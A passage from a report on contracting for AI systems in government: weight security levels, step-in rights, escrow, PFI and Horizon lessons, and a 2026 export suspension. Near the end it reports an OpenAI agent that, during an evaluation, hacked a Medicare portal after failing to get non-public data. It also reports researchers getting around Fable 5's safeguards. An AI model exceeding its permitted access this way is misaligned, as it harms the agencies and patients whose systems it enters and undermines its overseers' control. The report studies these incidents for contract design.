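Retiring a model can also disrupt its users. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users who had built their work or habits around the older model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface never lost access. A ministry should insist on at least that much protection, such as a guarantee that each version stays available for 26 weeks after its replacement enters service.

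The ministry should probably choose a fixed version and replace it on a schedule, with emergency fixes in between. It should also have the developer archive each retired version for as long as claimants can appeal decisions. An archived model may word its answer differently when rerun, but a working copy lets an investigator test whether a fault affected other people.

### Protecting the weights

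Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on the attackers each level should stop. RAND consulted 32 experts and presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard for certification.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
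|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary commercial data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Very few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
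| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strictly separated systems, links that carry data in only one direction, mathematically checked components |

Limits on outgoing data make a leading model's weights hard to steal because the weights are so large. If the ministry's system answers a million requests a month and each answer is 5 kilobytes, it sends out 5 gigabytes a month. Suppose the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the hardware allows only 10 gigabytes a month to leave. A thief who used the entire allowance would need almost 17 years to copy the weights through that connection.

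A large developer can probably reach SL3 with its own money and staff, since that level relies mostly on strict access rules, commercial products and thorough testing. But according to *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published in May 2025, researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which would fail even SL2. A rich company could plausibly buy the special hardware and isolated storage that SL4 requires, but they would slow its researchers down.

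A developer probably can't reach SL5 alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that no single AI company can deal with the threats it faces from states. They want governments to share secret intelligence with developers, help vet staff, and invest in protection that companies can't justify commercially. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a security firm that could profit from this spending, as the paper discloses. Their argument is still fairly strong, because a company has no spy agency to warn it of an attack and can't issue security clearances.

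The technology may be less of an obstacle. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that would run models but not train them, and describes the necessary technology as already proven. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software makes it hard to install a new model every 13 weeks, so a government might use such a site only for its most sensitive work and accept one or two updates a year.

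Nobody has yet settled how to check that a site meets these levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 standard and a framework from the government's AI centre. A contract signed now should therefore name a dated version of the standard it uses and specify who pays if a later version requires more.

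### Paying for the highest level

As with the skipped safety check, most of the harm from a stolen model may fall on the public instead of the developer. Suppose theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and SL5 would reduce the annual chance of theft from 3% to 1%. The protection is worth $20 million a year to the developer and $200 million to everyone else. If it costs $100 million a year, the developer won't buy it, even though its combined value is $220 million a year.

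RAND reviewed security rules in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies responsible for them had believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Governments can either require developers to spend on security or share the cost. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

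In the example, a fair split would have the developer pay the $20 million that the protection is worth to it and the state pay the other $80 million. The state's share should come from a national security budget, because the ministry pays the developer only $120 million a year and SL5 would protect the whole country, including people who never deal with the ministry. In return, the state should have the right to inspect the site and to recover its money if the developer lets its security lapse.

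Many ministries don't need this level. RAND points out that once a model's weights are public, protecting a particular copy from theft has no value. A ministry that checks forms with an open-weight model still has to protect its claimants' records and prevent tampering, but it can leave defending the most dangerous models to the agencies that use them.

### What happened when PFI contracts ended

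British authorities are starting to take back hundreds of buildings as their PFI contracts end. The law firm Beale & Co cites official forecasts that the number expiring each year will rise from 14 in 2025 to a peak of 65 in 2036.

The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) surveyed 107 contracts that had ended or were due to end within seven years, and received 75 replies. About 55% of respondents said they needed to know more about the condition of their assets. Half had no asset register listing what the contract covered and its condition, and 30% didn't monitor annual spending on maintenance. Around 35% lacked the access rights to check maintenance properly. Of those who had asked their contractor for information, a fifth found the contractor uncooperative.

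This can easily lead to disagreements over the assets' condition. More than a third of respondents expected a formal dispute, and 86% of the expected disputes concerned how much repair work the contractor owed. About a quarter had contracts that didn't specify how, or in what condition, the contractor should return the assets. Contractors also had a reason to neglect repairs in the last few years of a contract, since investors could keep whatever the company didn't spend. The National Audit Office thought neglect more likely where repairs cost more than the penalty for skipping them. Only nine respondents had already taken over their assets, and four of them were dissatisfied with the condition. Nine is too few to give a reliable failure rate, but many more contracts share the causes of these problems.

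Many authorities also started late. Official guidance recommends preparing seven years before a contract ends, but only 57% of respondents had started more than four years ahead. Authorities are often at a disadvantage in the negotiations too. In Britain, 182 authorities have only one PFI contract, while the ten largest investors own more than half of all the contracts and can learn from each negotiation. When one housing contract ended, the authority had to spend tens of millions of pounds to buy the homes it still needed.

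Experience since then suggests that seven years may not be enough. Thompson (2026), in *PFI contract expiry*, reports on a meeting of officials, investors and advisers who described missing fire strategies, patchy records and repeated changes of maintenance firm. One participant argued that a firm that falls far behind on planned maintenance rarely catches up fully. Much of the damage was done before the authority began to prepare. Good record-keeping has to begin when the service does, which should be easier for an AI system because software can log each change automatically.

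### What good condition means for a model

A model's weights stay the same throughout the contract, unlike a school's boiler, which wears out. The model still becomes outdated because laws change, attackers learn its weaknesses and better models appear. A clause requiring the developer to return it in its original condition would therefore be almost useless.

If the ministry has a right to the weights, good condition could mean that another team can get the model working. To test this, engineers from the next operator would install a copy on their own computers, using only the developer's written instructions, and run the 2,000 test claims. The hand-back would succeed if the copy made no more errors than the live service, allowing for chance. The copy should be the newest version the ministry has accepted, with all its filters and standing instructions. The developer should also supply security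 fixes for another year and hand over the equivalent of an asset register, listing every version, test result, incident and known fault.

If the ministry has bought only a service, there is no model to return. The developer can still hand over the claims data, the instructions written for the ministry, the test claims and the officials' corrections. These are in good condition if another developer can load and understand them without asking for help. They may stay useful for longer than the model, because the ministry can use them to test and adapt the next one.

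For anything these tests leave out, the contract could use the World Bank template's general standard of "Prudent Industry Practice", which means what a skilled and experienced operator would do in similar circumstances. This standard keeps up with the technology better than a fixed list would, but the parties may disagree about what it requires, so it should only supplement the tests.

Seven years is about a quarter of a typical PFI contract, so on the same scale the ministry would start formal preparations 15 months before its five-year contract ends. An independent inspector could then list the outstanding work and estimate its cost. If the estimate were $4 million, the ministry might hold back $5 million from the next few payments and release it as the developer finished each item. The developer would lose more by leaving the work undone than by doing it. The ministry should keep part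 of the money until the next operator has run the service for a month, because the National Audit Office found that authorities have few ways to make a contractor finish its repairs once the contract is over.

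## Taking over when the contractor fails

If the developer can't or won't provide the service, the ministry can stop paying, but claims will still go unprocessed. A step-in right lets the ministry run the service itself, or have another firm run it, until the developer is ready to resume or the contract ends. Many public contracts include this right, but authorities often hesitate to use it. An AI system would also be harder to take over than a building.

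### How a step-in works

The contract has to define the events that allow the authority to step in. The World Bank's *Sample Term Sheet*, a template for handing existing public assets to a private operator, includes emergencies, serious risks to the public or the environment, and serious risks of material damage to property. Under these terms, the authority doesn't have to prove a breach, which saves time. An AI contract could add events that are easy to recognise, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or the theft of the model's weights.

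The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2025), the British government's template for large service contracts, also limits the right. The authority can't step in over a failure if the supplier shows that the authority caused it, for example by sending data late. It also can't step in while force majeure, meaning an event outside the parties' control, prevents the supplier from working. The force majeure limit makes sense if a flood has closed a hospital, because the authority could do no better than the supplier. But it might stop the ministry from switching to a copy of the AI system that still works, so the ministry should negotiate an exception.

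After one of these events, the authority sends a notice stating which services it will run, why, and from what date. The ministry's claims processing would stop within minutes of an outage, so its contract should allow notice by telephone, with written confirmation the same day.

Contractors normally get time to fix a problem before the authority can end the contract. Under the World Bank's terms, the authority sends a remedial notice with a deadline. If the operator misses the deadline, the authority can give at least 30 days' notice of termination, and the operator has 15 days to dispute it before an expert. In an emergency, the authority can step in without waiting for this process. For a less urgent failure, the ministry might give the developer a few hours to restore a stopped service, or two weeks to correct a rising error rate.

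The ministry can take over all or part of the service. If the developer loosens a filter without permission, for example, the ministry might take control of the filters and leave the developer to run the computers. The developer's engineers would have to follow the ministry's instructions during the takeover, and the contract should name the people who must stay available. The ministry also needs direct agreements with the main subcontractors, such as the cloud company, so that they keep working for it if the developer drops out.

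A British supplier normally bears its own costs during a step-in. But the authority reimburses its reasonable extra expenses for some types of event, including certain risks and legal duties that the supplier's default did not mainly cause. Without such reimbursement, a developer might resist a precautionary takeover because it would lose money despite having done nothing wrong.

To return the service, the authority sends a step-out notice. At least 20 working days before the return date, the supplier must submit a plan for resuming work, and the authority has to approve it. An AI developer's plan should name the version it intends to run, because since the takeover it may have released a new one that the authority has never tested.

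If no credible plan emerges, the authority can terminate the contract, but this can be expensive. NISTA's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024) warns that even after a contractor defaults, the authority may have to pay it a substantial sum for the remaining value of the contract, minus the cost of putting things right. If that cost exceeds the contract's value, the contractor owes the authority money, but an insolvent company is unlikely to pay. A disputed termination can last for years and cost millions of pounds in legal fees. If large payment deductions bankrupt the contractor, its lenders may also argue that the authority caused the default.

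### Lenders may have the right to act first

In a PFI contract, the lenders usually have priority over the authority. After a default, the authority has to give the lenders time to decide whether to step in and rescue the project before it can terminate the contract. Until they decide, the authority also can't take over the project company's agreements with its subcontractors. NISTA reports that authorities often don't take over those agreements, partly because of the lenders' priority and partly because doing so exposes the authorities to greater risk.

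Lenders insist on this arrangement to protect their loans. It can also help the public, since a bank may replace a bad operator at the bank's own expense. But banks will do this only if they are likely to recover more than they spend. They had less reason to try with Metronet, which maintained much of the London Underground, because the public sector had guaranteed 95% of its debt.

Insolvency weakens the authority's position further. The administrator or liquidator works for the creditors, and may stop the service or stop paying the firms that provide it. According to NISTA's *Project company insolvency*, lenders and insolvency practitioners can also take cash that the project company had set aside for its subcontractors.

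The hypothetical ministry's developer has not borrowed money for this contract, but whoever owns the computers may have borrowed against them. The lenders could seize or sell the machines just when the ministry needed them. The ministry could ask the lenders to agree in advance to keep the machines running for 90 days after a default, as long as the ministry pays the bills.

### Birmingham prison

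In October 2011 the security company G4S took over Birmingham prison under a 15-year contract, the first time a British government had moved an existing public prison to private management. More than 500 prisoners rioted there in December 2016. Inspectors who visited in the summer of 2018 found widespread violence and drug use, filthy conditions and staff who locked themselves in offices. The chief inspector blamed both G4S and the officials who were supposed to monitor the contract.

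The Ministry of Justice took over the prison on 20 August 2018, initially for six months. It sent a new governor and 30 extra officers and reduced the prison's population by about 300. In February 2019 it extended the takeover, and in April it announced that G4S would lose the contract. The prison returned permanently to the public sector on 1 July 2019, and G4S paid £9.9 million towards the cost of the takeover and essential maintenance.

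The step-in worked in that the prison never closed and the state recovered money from the contractor. But officials waited 20 months after the riot before stepping in. They could then act quickly because the government already owned the building and could borrow experienced staff from the hundred or so other prisons it ran. A ministry with one AI system has no similar reserve of engineers. The government also reduced the prison's workload by moving 300 prisoners elsewhere. A ministry can't do the same with its claims, although officials could process the most urgent ones by hand.

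### Carillion and resolution plans

Carillion's collapse tested continuity differently, because the whole company failed at once. It had about 420 public contracts, for work such as school meals, hospital cleaning and prison maintenance. It went into liquidation on 15 January 2018 with £29 million in cash and liabilities of nearly £7 billion.

The Official Receiver, a public official who handles insolvencies, took control of Carillion and used government money to keep paying staff and suppliers. Most services continued while he transferred the contracts to other firms. That June, the National Audit Office reported that the liquidation would cost taxpayers an estimated £148 million. Construction was disrupted more than services were. The large hospitals Carillion had been building in Liverpool and the West Midlands opened years late, in 2022 and 2024 respectively.

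In November 2018 the UK government announced that large suppliers, including Capita, Serco and Sopra Steria, would prepare resolution plans, often called living wills. Such a plan describes the company's contracts, subsidiaries and main dependencies, so that somebody else can keep public services running if the company fails. The idea came from banking, where regulators had demanded similar plans after the 2008 financial crisis. The Cabinet Office's standard contract now includes a schedule on resolution planning, and a supplier that ignores its duties under that schedule can't use the force majeure clause to excuse its failures. That gives companies a reason to take the plans seriously, although a plan will be of little use in a crisis if nobody updates it.

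A developer's plan would need to list every copy of the model the ministry uses, the people who can unlock it, and the outside services it depends on. Carillion's cleaners and cooks could keep doing the same jobs for a new employer, but an AI developer's liquidator might have to keep an expensive engineering team and data centre running. Creditors would also want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The ministry should therefore agree on a price for temporary use of the system before the developer gets into financial trouble.

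### Running the model the next morning

Suppose the developer shuts down at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday and the ministry needs the system by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Copying 2 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half an hour. But the ministry would need much more than the weights, and an escrow deposit could supply only some of it.

| What the ministry needs | Can escrow supply it? | What else has to be ready |
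|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Yes | A fresh deposit for each version in use |
| Serving software | Yes | Instructions that an outside team can follow |
| Computers | No | Reserved machines, or the right to take over the developer's rental contract |
| Encryption keys and passwords | Yes | The ministry's own control of accounts and network addresses |
| Safeguards | Partly | Staff to read the logs, and agreements with firms that supply filters |
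| Licences | Documents only | Permission from the developer and its suppliers that survives bankruptcy |
| Trained operators | No | People who have run this system before |

Computers are likely to be a bottleneck. If the developer rents them, the ministry may be able to take over the rental contract and keep using the same machines. If the developer owns its data centre, the ministry has to find equivalent capacity elsewhere, and cloud companies may have none available at short notice.

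Safeguards are easy to overlook because the model can answer questions without them. Some filters are AI models that the developer uses for all its customers and may not want to hand over. The ministry should keep the system off until filters are working and somebody is watching the logs, even if this means missing the 8 a.m. deadline.

Operators take the longest to replace. A new team needs weeks to learn how the system behaves under load and which warnings matter. A government might try to force the developer to keep working, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. But that would not help if the developer's engineers had already left.

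### Checking an escrow deposit and keeping it current

Escrow agents can check a deposit at several levels. At a minimum, they compare digital fingerprints of the files with those of the version in service. This shows that the files match but not that they work. In a better test, engineers install everything on clean computers with no connection to the developer, and may discover that the serving software needs a password from the developer's server or that the deposit lacks one of the filters. For a full test, they then run the installed system on the 2,000 past claims that the ministry uses to accept new versions.

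A deposit also goes out of date. If the developer releases a version every 13 weeks but deposits one only once a year, the deposited version matches the live one for 13 weeks of the year. The simplest remedy is for the ministry to accept each new version only once its deposit has been verified, which gives the developer a reason to deposit on time. Filters and standing instructions change more often than weights, so the agent should collect those automatically every night.

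The contract has to specify when the agent releases the deposit. Bankruptcy is the usual trigger, but the ministry would also need the deposit if the developer withdrew the service, refused to restore it, or sold the business to an unacceptable buyer. A dispute over release could take too long to resolve. If each day of delay did $2 million in harm to the public, waiting 30 days for an expert's decision would do $60 million in harm.

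A developer will resist immediate release, since a ministry could obtain a $2 billion model by falsely claiming a default. One compromise is to release the deposit at once to a sealed data centre, where the ministry can run the model but not copy it, while the standing panel decides whether the release was justified. If it wasn't, the ministry would return the deposit and pay a fixed sum. The agent would have to protect the weights as securely as the developer does, because a thief could steal them from whichever site was easier to break into.

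The right to use the deposit must survive the developer's bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using licensed software as long as it keeps paying, even if the bankrupt supplier abandons the contract. Other countries' laws differ. A right to use the model also doesn't oblige anyone to maintain it.

### A standby operator, a second supplier or a weaker model

A standby operator keeps a copy of the current system and practises running it, so it can take over when the developer stops. Alternatively, the ministry can give part of its work to a second supplier with a different model, or keep a less capable open-weight model that its own staff can run. These back-ups protect against different problems.

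| Problem | Standby operator | Second supplier | Weaker model run by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer goes bankrupt | Helps if the licence survives | Helps | Helps |
| Developer withdraws the service | Helps if withdrawal releases the deposit | Helps | Helps |
| Model has a serious fault | Doesn't help, as it has the same fault | Probably helps | Probably helps |
| Government suspends the model | Doesn't help | Helps unless the order covers both models | Usually helps |
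| Foreign government cuts off its country's models | Doesn't help | Helps if the supplier is elsewhere | Usually helps |

Suppose a standby operator charges $0.5 million a month, or $6 million a year. If each day of outage costs the public $2 million, the standby pays for itself by preventing three days of outage a year, or 15 days over the five-year contract. The ministry pays the contractor about $0.33 million a day, so the $2 million figure assumes that an outage does about six times as much harm as the service costs. That is plausible if late benefits leave people unable to pay their rent. For a translation service whose outages cost the public $100,000 a day, the standby would have to prevent 60 days of outage a year, and the ministry would do better without one.

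The three-day figure also assumes that the standby always works. If it started promptly only half the time, the developer's outages would have to total six days a year to justify its cost. Rehearsals can make a prompt start more likely. Twice a year, the standby could process 5% of live claims for a day while officials compared its answers with the developer's.

The standby would be paid $0.5 million a month, an eighth of what the developer spends on computing, so it couldn't afford to keep a full set of computers idle. The fee would cover its staff, its preparation and a small reserve of machines. The standby would also need the right to use the developer's rented computers in an emergency.

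If a second supplier normally processes 10% of claims, it has daily practice, officials already know its system, and the ministry has a contract ready. But it may not be able to process ten times as many claims at short notice. The ministry also has to test two systems, and people with identical claims might get different answers depending on which supplier handles them.

The weaker model may be the best value. Suppose it can safely process 60% of claims and costs $0.2 million a month to keep ready. If the harm from an outage is proportional to the number of unprocessed claims, the model saves $1.2 million per day of outage and pays for itself after two such days a year. Officials would process the remaining claims by hand, starting with the most urgent. The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, which the ministry could measure by testing the model on a sample of past claims. A weaker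 model might be worth much less for defending a network against new attacks.

### The June 2026 suspension

A service can also stop when the contractor has not defaulted. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the US government effectively shut both down.

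Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order, an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to NewsTimes (2026), which quoted the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

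According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also allow the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick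 named China and Russia.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government removed the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and its users waited about 19 days to get it back.

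The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique gave no access to Mythos 5's unusual abilities. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

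The legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it is a considerable stretch to say Anthropic exports the model to people who send it questions, because they never see its weights or code. The department might reply that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own. Mayer Brown notes that the department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

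Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and lost access to the model despite its contract. It sued the US government, asserting a "contractual right" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports, so no court decided whether it had that right.

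A ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have been in much the same position. At $2 million a day, a 19-day outage would have cost the public $38 million. If its contract followed the British template and treated the order as force majeure, the ministry would not have had to pay for the missing service. But it could not have stepped in, and it could have ended the contract on force majeure grounds only after 90 days. Under the World Bank's terms, a government action that stops the contractor from working can entitle the contractor to compensation, so the ministry might have owed Anthropic money because of another department's order.

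A foreign ministry would have had even fewer options. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the United States can cut allied users off from a leading model overnight. Escrow might not have helped, because the letter covered transfers within a country as well as exports. Even if an escrow agent in London already had the weights, it might have needed an American licence to hand them to a British ministry. A copy already running in the ministry's own data centre would have been safer, though its legal position would still have been uncertain.

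Two inexpensive precautions could have reduced the damage. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a ministry with an older one tested and ready could have switched to it that evening. An American ministry could also have had the developer run a separate copy of the model, open only to staff whose citizenship the ministry had already verified. The order did not bar American users, so Anthropic would have had less reason to cut off these staff.

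When the service came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before during routine programming. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. After a suspension like this, a ministry should repeat its acceptance tests before it resumes sending live claims to the system.

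### The contractor keeps its own copy

When the Ministry of Justice took over Birmingham prison, G4S stopped running it. When a ministry takes over an AI service, it has a working copy of the model, but the developer still has the original and can keep running it for other customers. This hardly matters if the developer has gone bankrupt or withdrawn the service, but much more if the ministry stepped in because the developer was running the model dangerously.

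The ministry can at least protect its own service. On the day of the takeover, it should block the developer's access to claimants' records, replace every key the developer's staff knew, and check the serving software for hidden ways back in. The contract might also require the developer to delete the version it adapted for the ministry, but an auditor can't prove that no other copy exists.

Stopping the developer from using its own model would take a legal power outside the contract. The June order came close, leading Anthropic to cut off all its customers within hours, but Anthropic still had the weights. The order also didn't give the government a system to run, so a state that wanted to restrain a developer and keep a public service going would have to prepare for each separately.

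The developer also keeps the update process, so the ministry's copy would gradually fall behind newer models, and the ministry would have to fix any newly discovered weaknesses itself. The ministry should therefore start looking for a new supplier as soon as it doubts that the developer will return, even if the copy still works well.

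## Accountability to the public and the courts

After a failure, someone has to explain what went wrong and compensate the people it hurt. In principle, the developer answers to the ministry under the contract, the ministry answers to parliament and the public auditors, and claimants can complain to either or take them to court. But the developer may hold all the evidence, and the ministry may tell parliament that the system is the developer's business or may not understand it well enough to say anything useful. Claimants have no contract with the developer and can't see the records that would prove a mistake. The British Post Office scandal, which began with a contract, involved all of these problems.

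### How the Post Office bought Horizon

Postmasters run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. Horizon is the computer system that records sales and calculates how much cash each branch should hold. In May 1996 the Post Office and the Benefits Agency, which paid social security, jointly hired Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, to build, finance and operate the system. The contract was one of the first Private Finance Initiative contracts for information technology. According to the National Audit Office's *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* (2000), the purchasers expected to pay Pathway about £1 billion.

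When the purchasers signed the contract with ICL Pathway, they still had 289 points of detail to agree. The National Audit Office also found a perception that the purchasers had less "need to know" how the system worked because the supplier was responsible for delivery. The purchasers set up a 150-strong team to oversee the project. In a 1999 memorandum to a parliamentary committee, ICL Pathway complained that this team had treated a private finance contract like an ordinary purchase, and reported that an independent review had led to the team's abolition. This is the account of a contractor that the purchasers had accused of breaching the contract. But any contractor given an output specification could make the same complaint, because the specification leaves the method to the contractor. For an accounting system, the method includes how the contractor finds and corrects errors in the accounts.

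In May 1999, after long delays, the government dropped the part of the project that paid benefits. ICL still had to automate about 19,000 post offices, now for a fixed price instead of a fee per transaction. Fujitsu, a Japanese company that already owned part of ICL, later absorbed ICL.

### Who held the records and who vouched for them

Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, a High Court ruling on the reliability of the Horizon system, points out that Fujitsu operated Horizon, not the Post Office. Fujitsu charged the Post Office for requests for audit data, and one side issue in the case was whether these charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking. A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall therefore depended on the Post Office to request the evidence and on Fujitsu to produce it.

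The court also had to decide whether anyone could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said publicly in 2015 that Fujitsu staff had changed branch data remotely, and the court found that they could. Even the Post Office's lawyers seem to have lacked full information about this access. Less than four weeks before the trial, when Horizon had been running for almost 20 years, Gribben (2019), in *Email Jonathan Gribben to Matthew Lenton*, told Fujitsu that the lawyers wanted to draw up a document setting out who had remote access and how it was audited.

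The Post Office also had little financial reason to doubt the figures. If Horizon wrongly showed £5,000 missing and the postmaster paid it, the Post Office gained £5,000. An authority should check who pays for a system's mistakes. If it is someone outside the contract, neither party may look very hard for them.

The Post Office brought criminal cases itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that it prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. In 2000 English law stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly. Courts presumed it was unless the defendant could point to evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

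Fujitsu also supplied an expert witness, its engineer Gareth Jenkins, who gave evidence about Horizon in several prosecutions. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a lawyer at the firm that handled the Post Office's cases, advised that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and should not give expert evidence again. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties. The *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’*, written for the Court of Appeal, shows that the Post Office's side planned to give the advice to convicted postmasters only in December 2020, more than seven years after Clarke wrote it.

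In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, which came from prosecutions between 2003 and 2013. It held that those 39 postmasters could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience.

### What the inquiry has found so far

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concludes that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon went into use that it could show losses that had never happened. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. Postmasters complained almost from the start, and members of parliament took up their cases, but the Post Office kept resisting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and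 the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. By law, the inquiry can't rule on anyone's criminal or civil liability.

The Post Office Horizon inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. In July 2026 its chair wrote that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away, partly because he has to warn everyone he criticises and consider their replies (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). They hope to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

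The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts the compensation paid to over 14,000 claimants at about £1,731 million by the end of September 2026. Taxpayers have funded this compensation, which exceeds the original contract's expected cost before adjusting for inflation. Fujitsu accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. In October 2025 the government was still discussing that contribution and expected no conclusion before the final report, according to the parliamentary record at Parallel Parliament (2025).

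Public auditors could not have done much to catch the problem early. The head of the National Audit Office had some rights to see Pathway's records, but only to examine how the social security department spent its money. He had no statutory right to audit the Post Office's side of the contract, which was the side that survived.

The hypothetical ministry could avoid the worst of this with a few contract clauses. The developer would send the ministry a copy of every log as the system created it, and record every change its staff made to a claimant's file and who made it. It would keep a list of known faults and give it to any court or tribunal that relied on the system's output. An expert from outside both organisations would give any technical evidence. If the ministry accused someone of fraud, it would have to prove the case with bank statements, interviews or other evidence that didn't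 come from the system.

### The Medicare breach

Horizon's contractor stayed silent about faults for years. In a more recent case, the delay lasted months, and the company responsible wasn't a contractor for the service it harmed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during an internal evaluation tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

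OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

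| Stage | Time taken | What a contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring, with an alarm when an agent leaves its permitted area |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | A short notice within 24 hours of suspicion, with details to follow |
| Email to the first reader | About 36 hours | A telephone call to a duty officer, who has to acknowledge it |
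| Email to the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 9 days | A list of offices that the ministry must alert within 24 hours |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. By then, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. Sam Altman had declined to appear before the committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with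 partial information". It also reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Kwon told the committee that staff had contacted technical people because they had treated the breach as a technical matter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but this is OpenAI's own account, and one fast notice doesn't show how the company will behave without outside scrutiny. OpenAI also supports a mandatory reporting law, which the Australian government is considering.

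### What an incident clause should require

The 72-hour rule in the American standard clause would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the weeks before discovery. The ministry's contract should therefore also require the developer to monitor its agents and check the logs within a fixed time, perhaps seven days.

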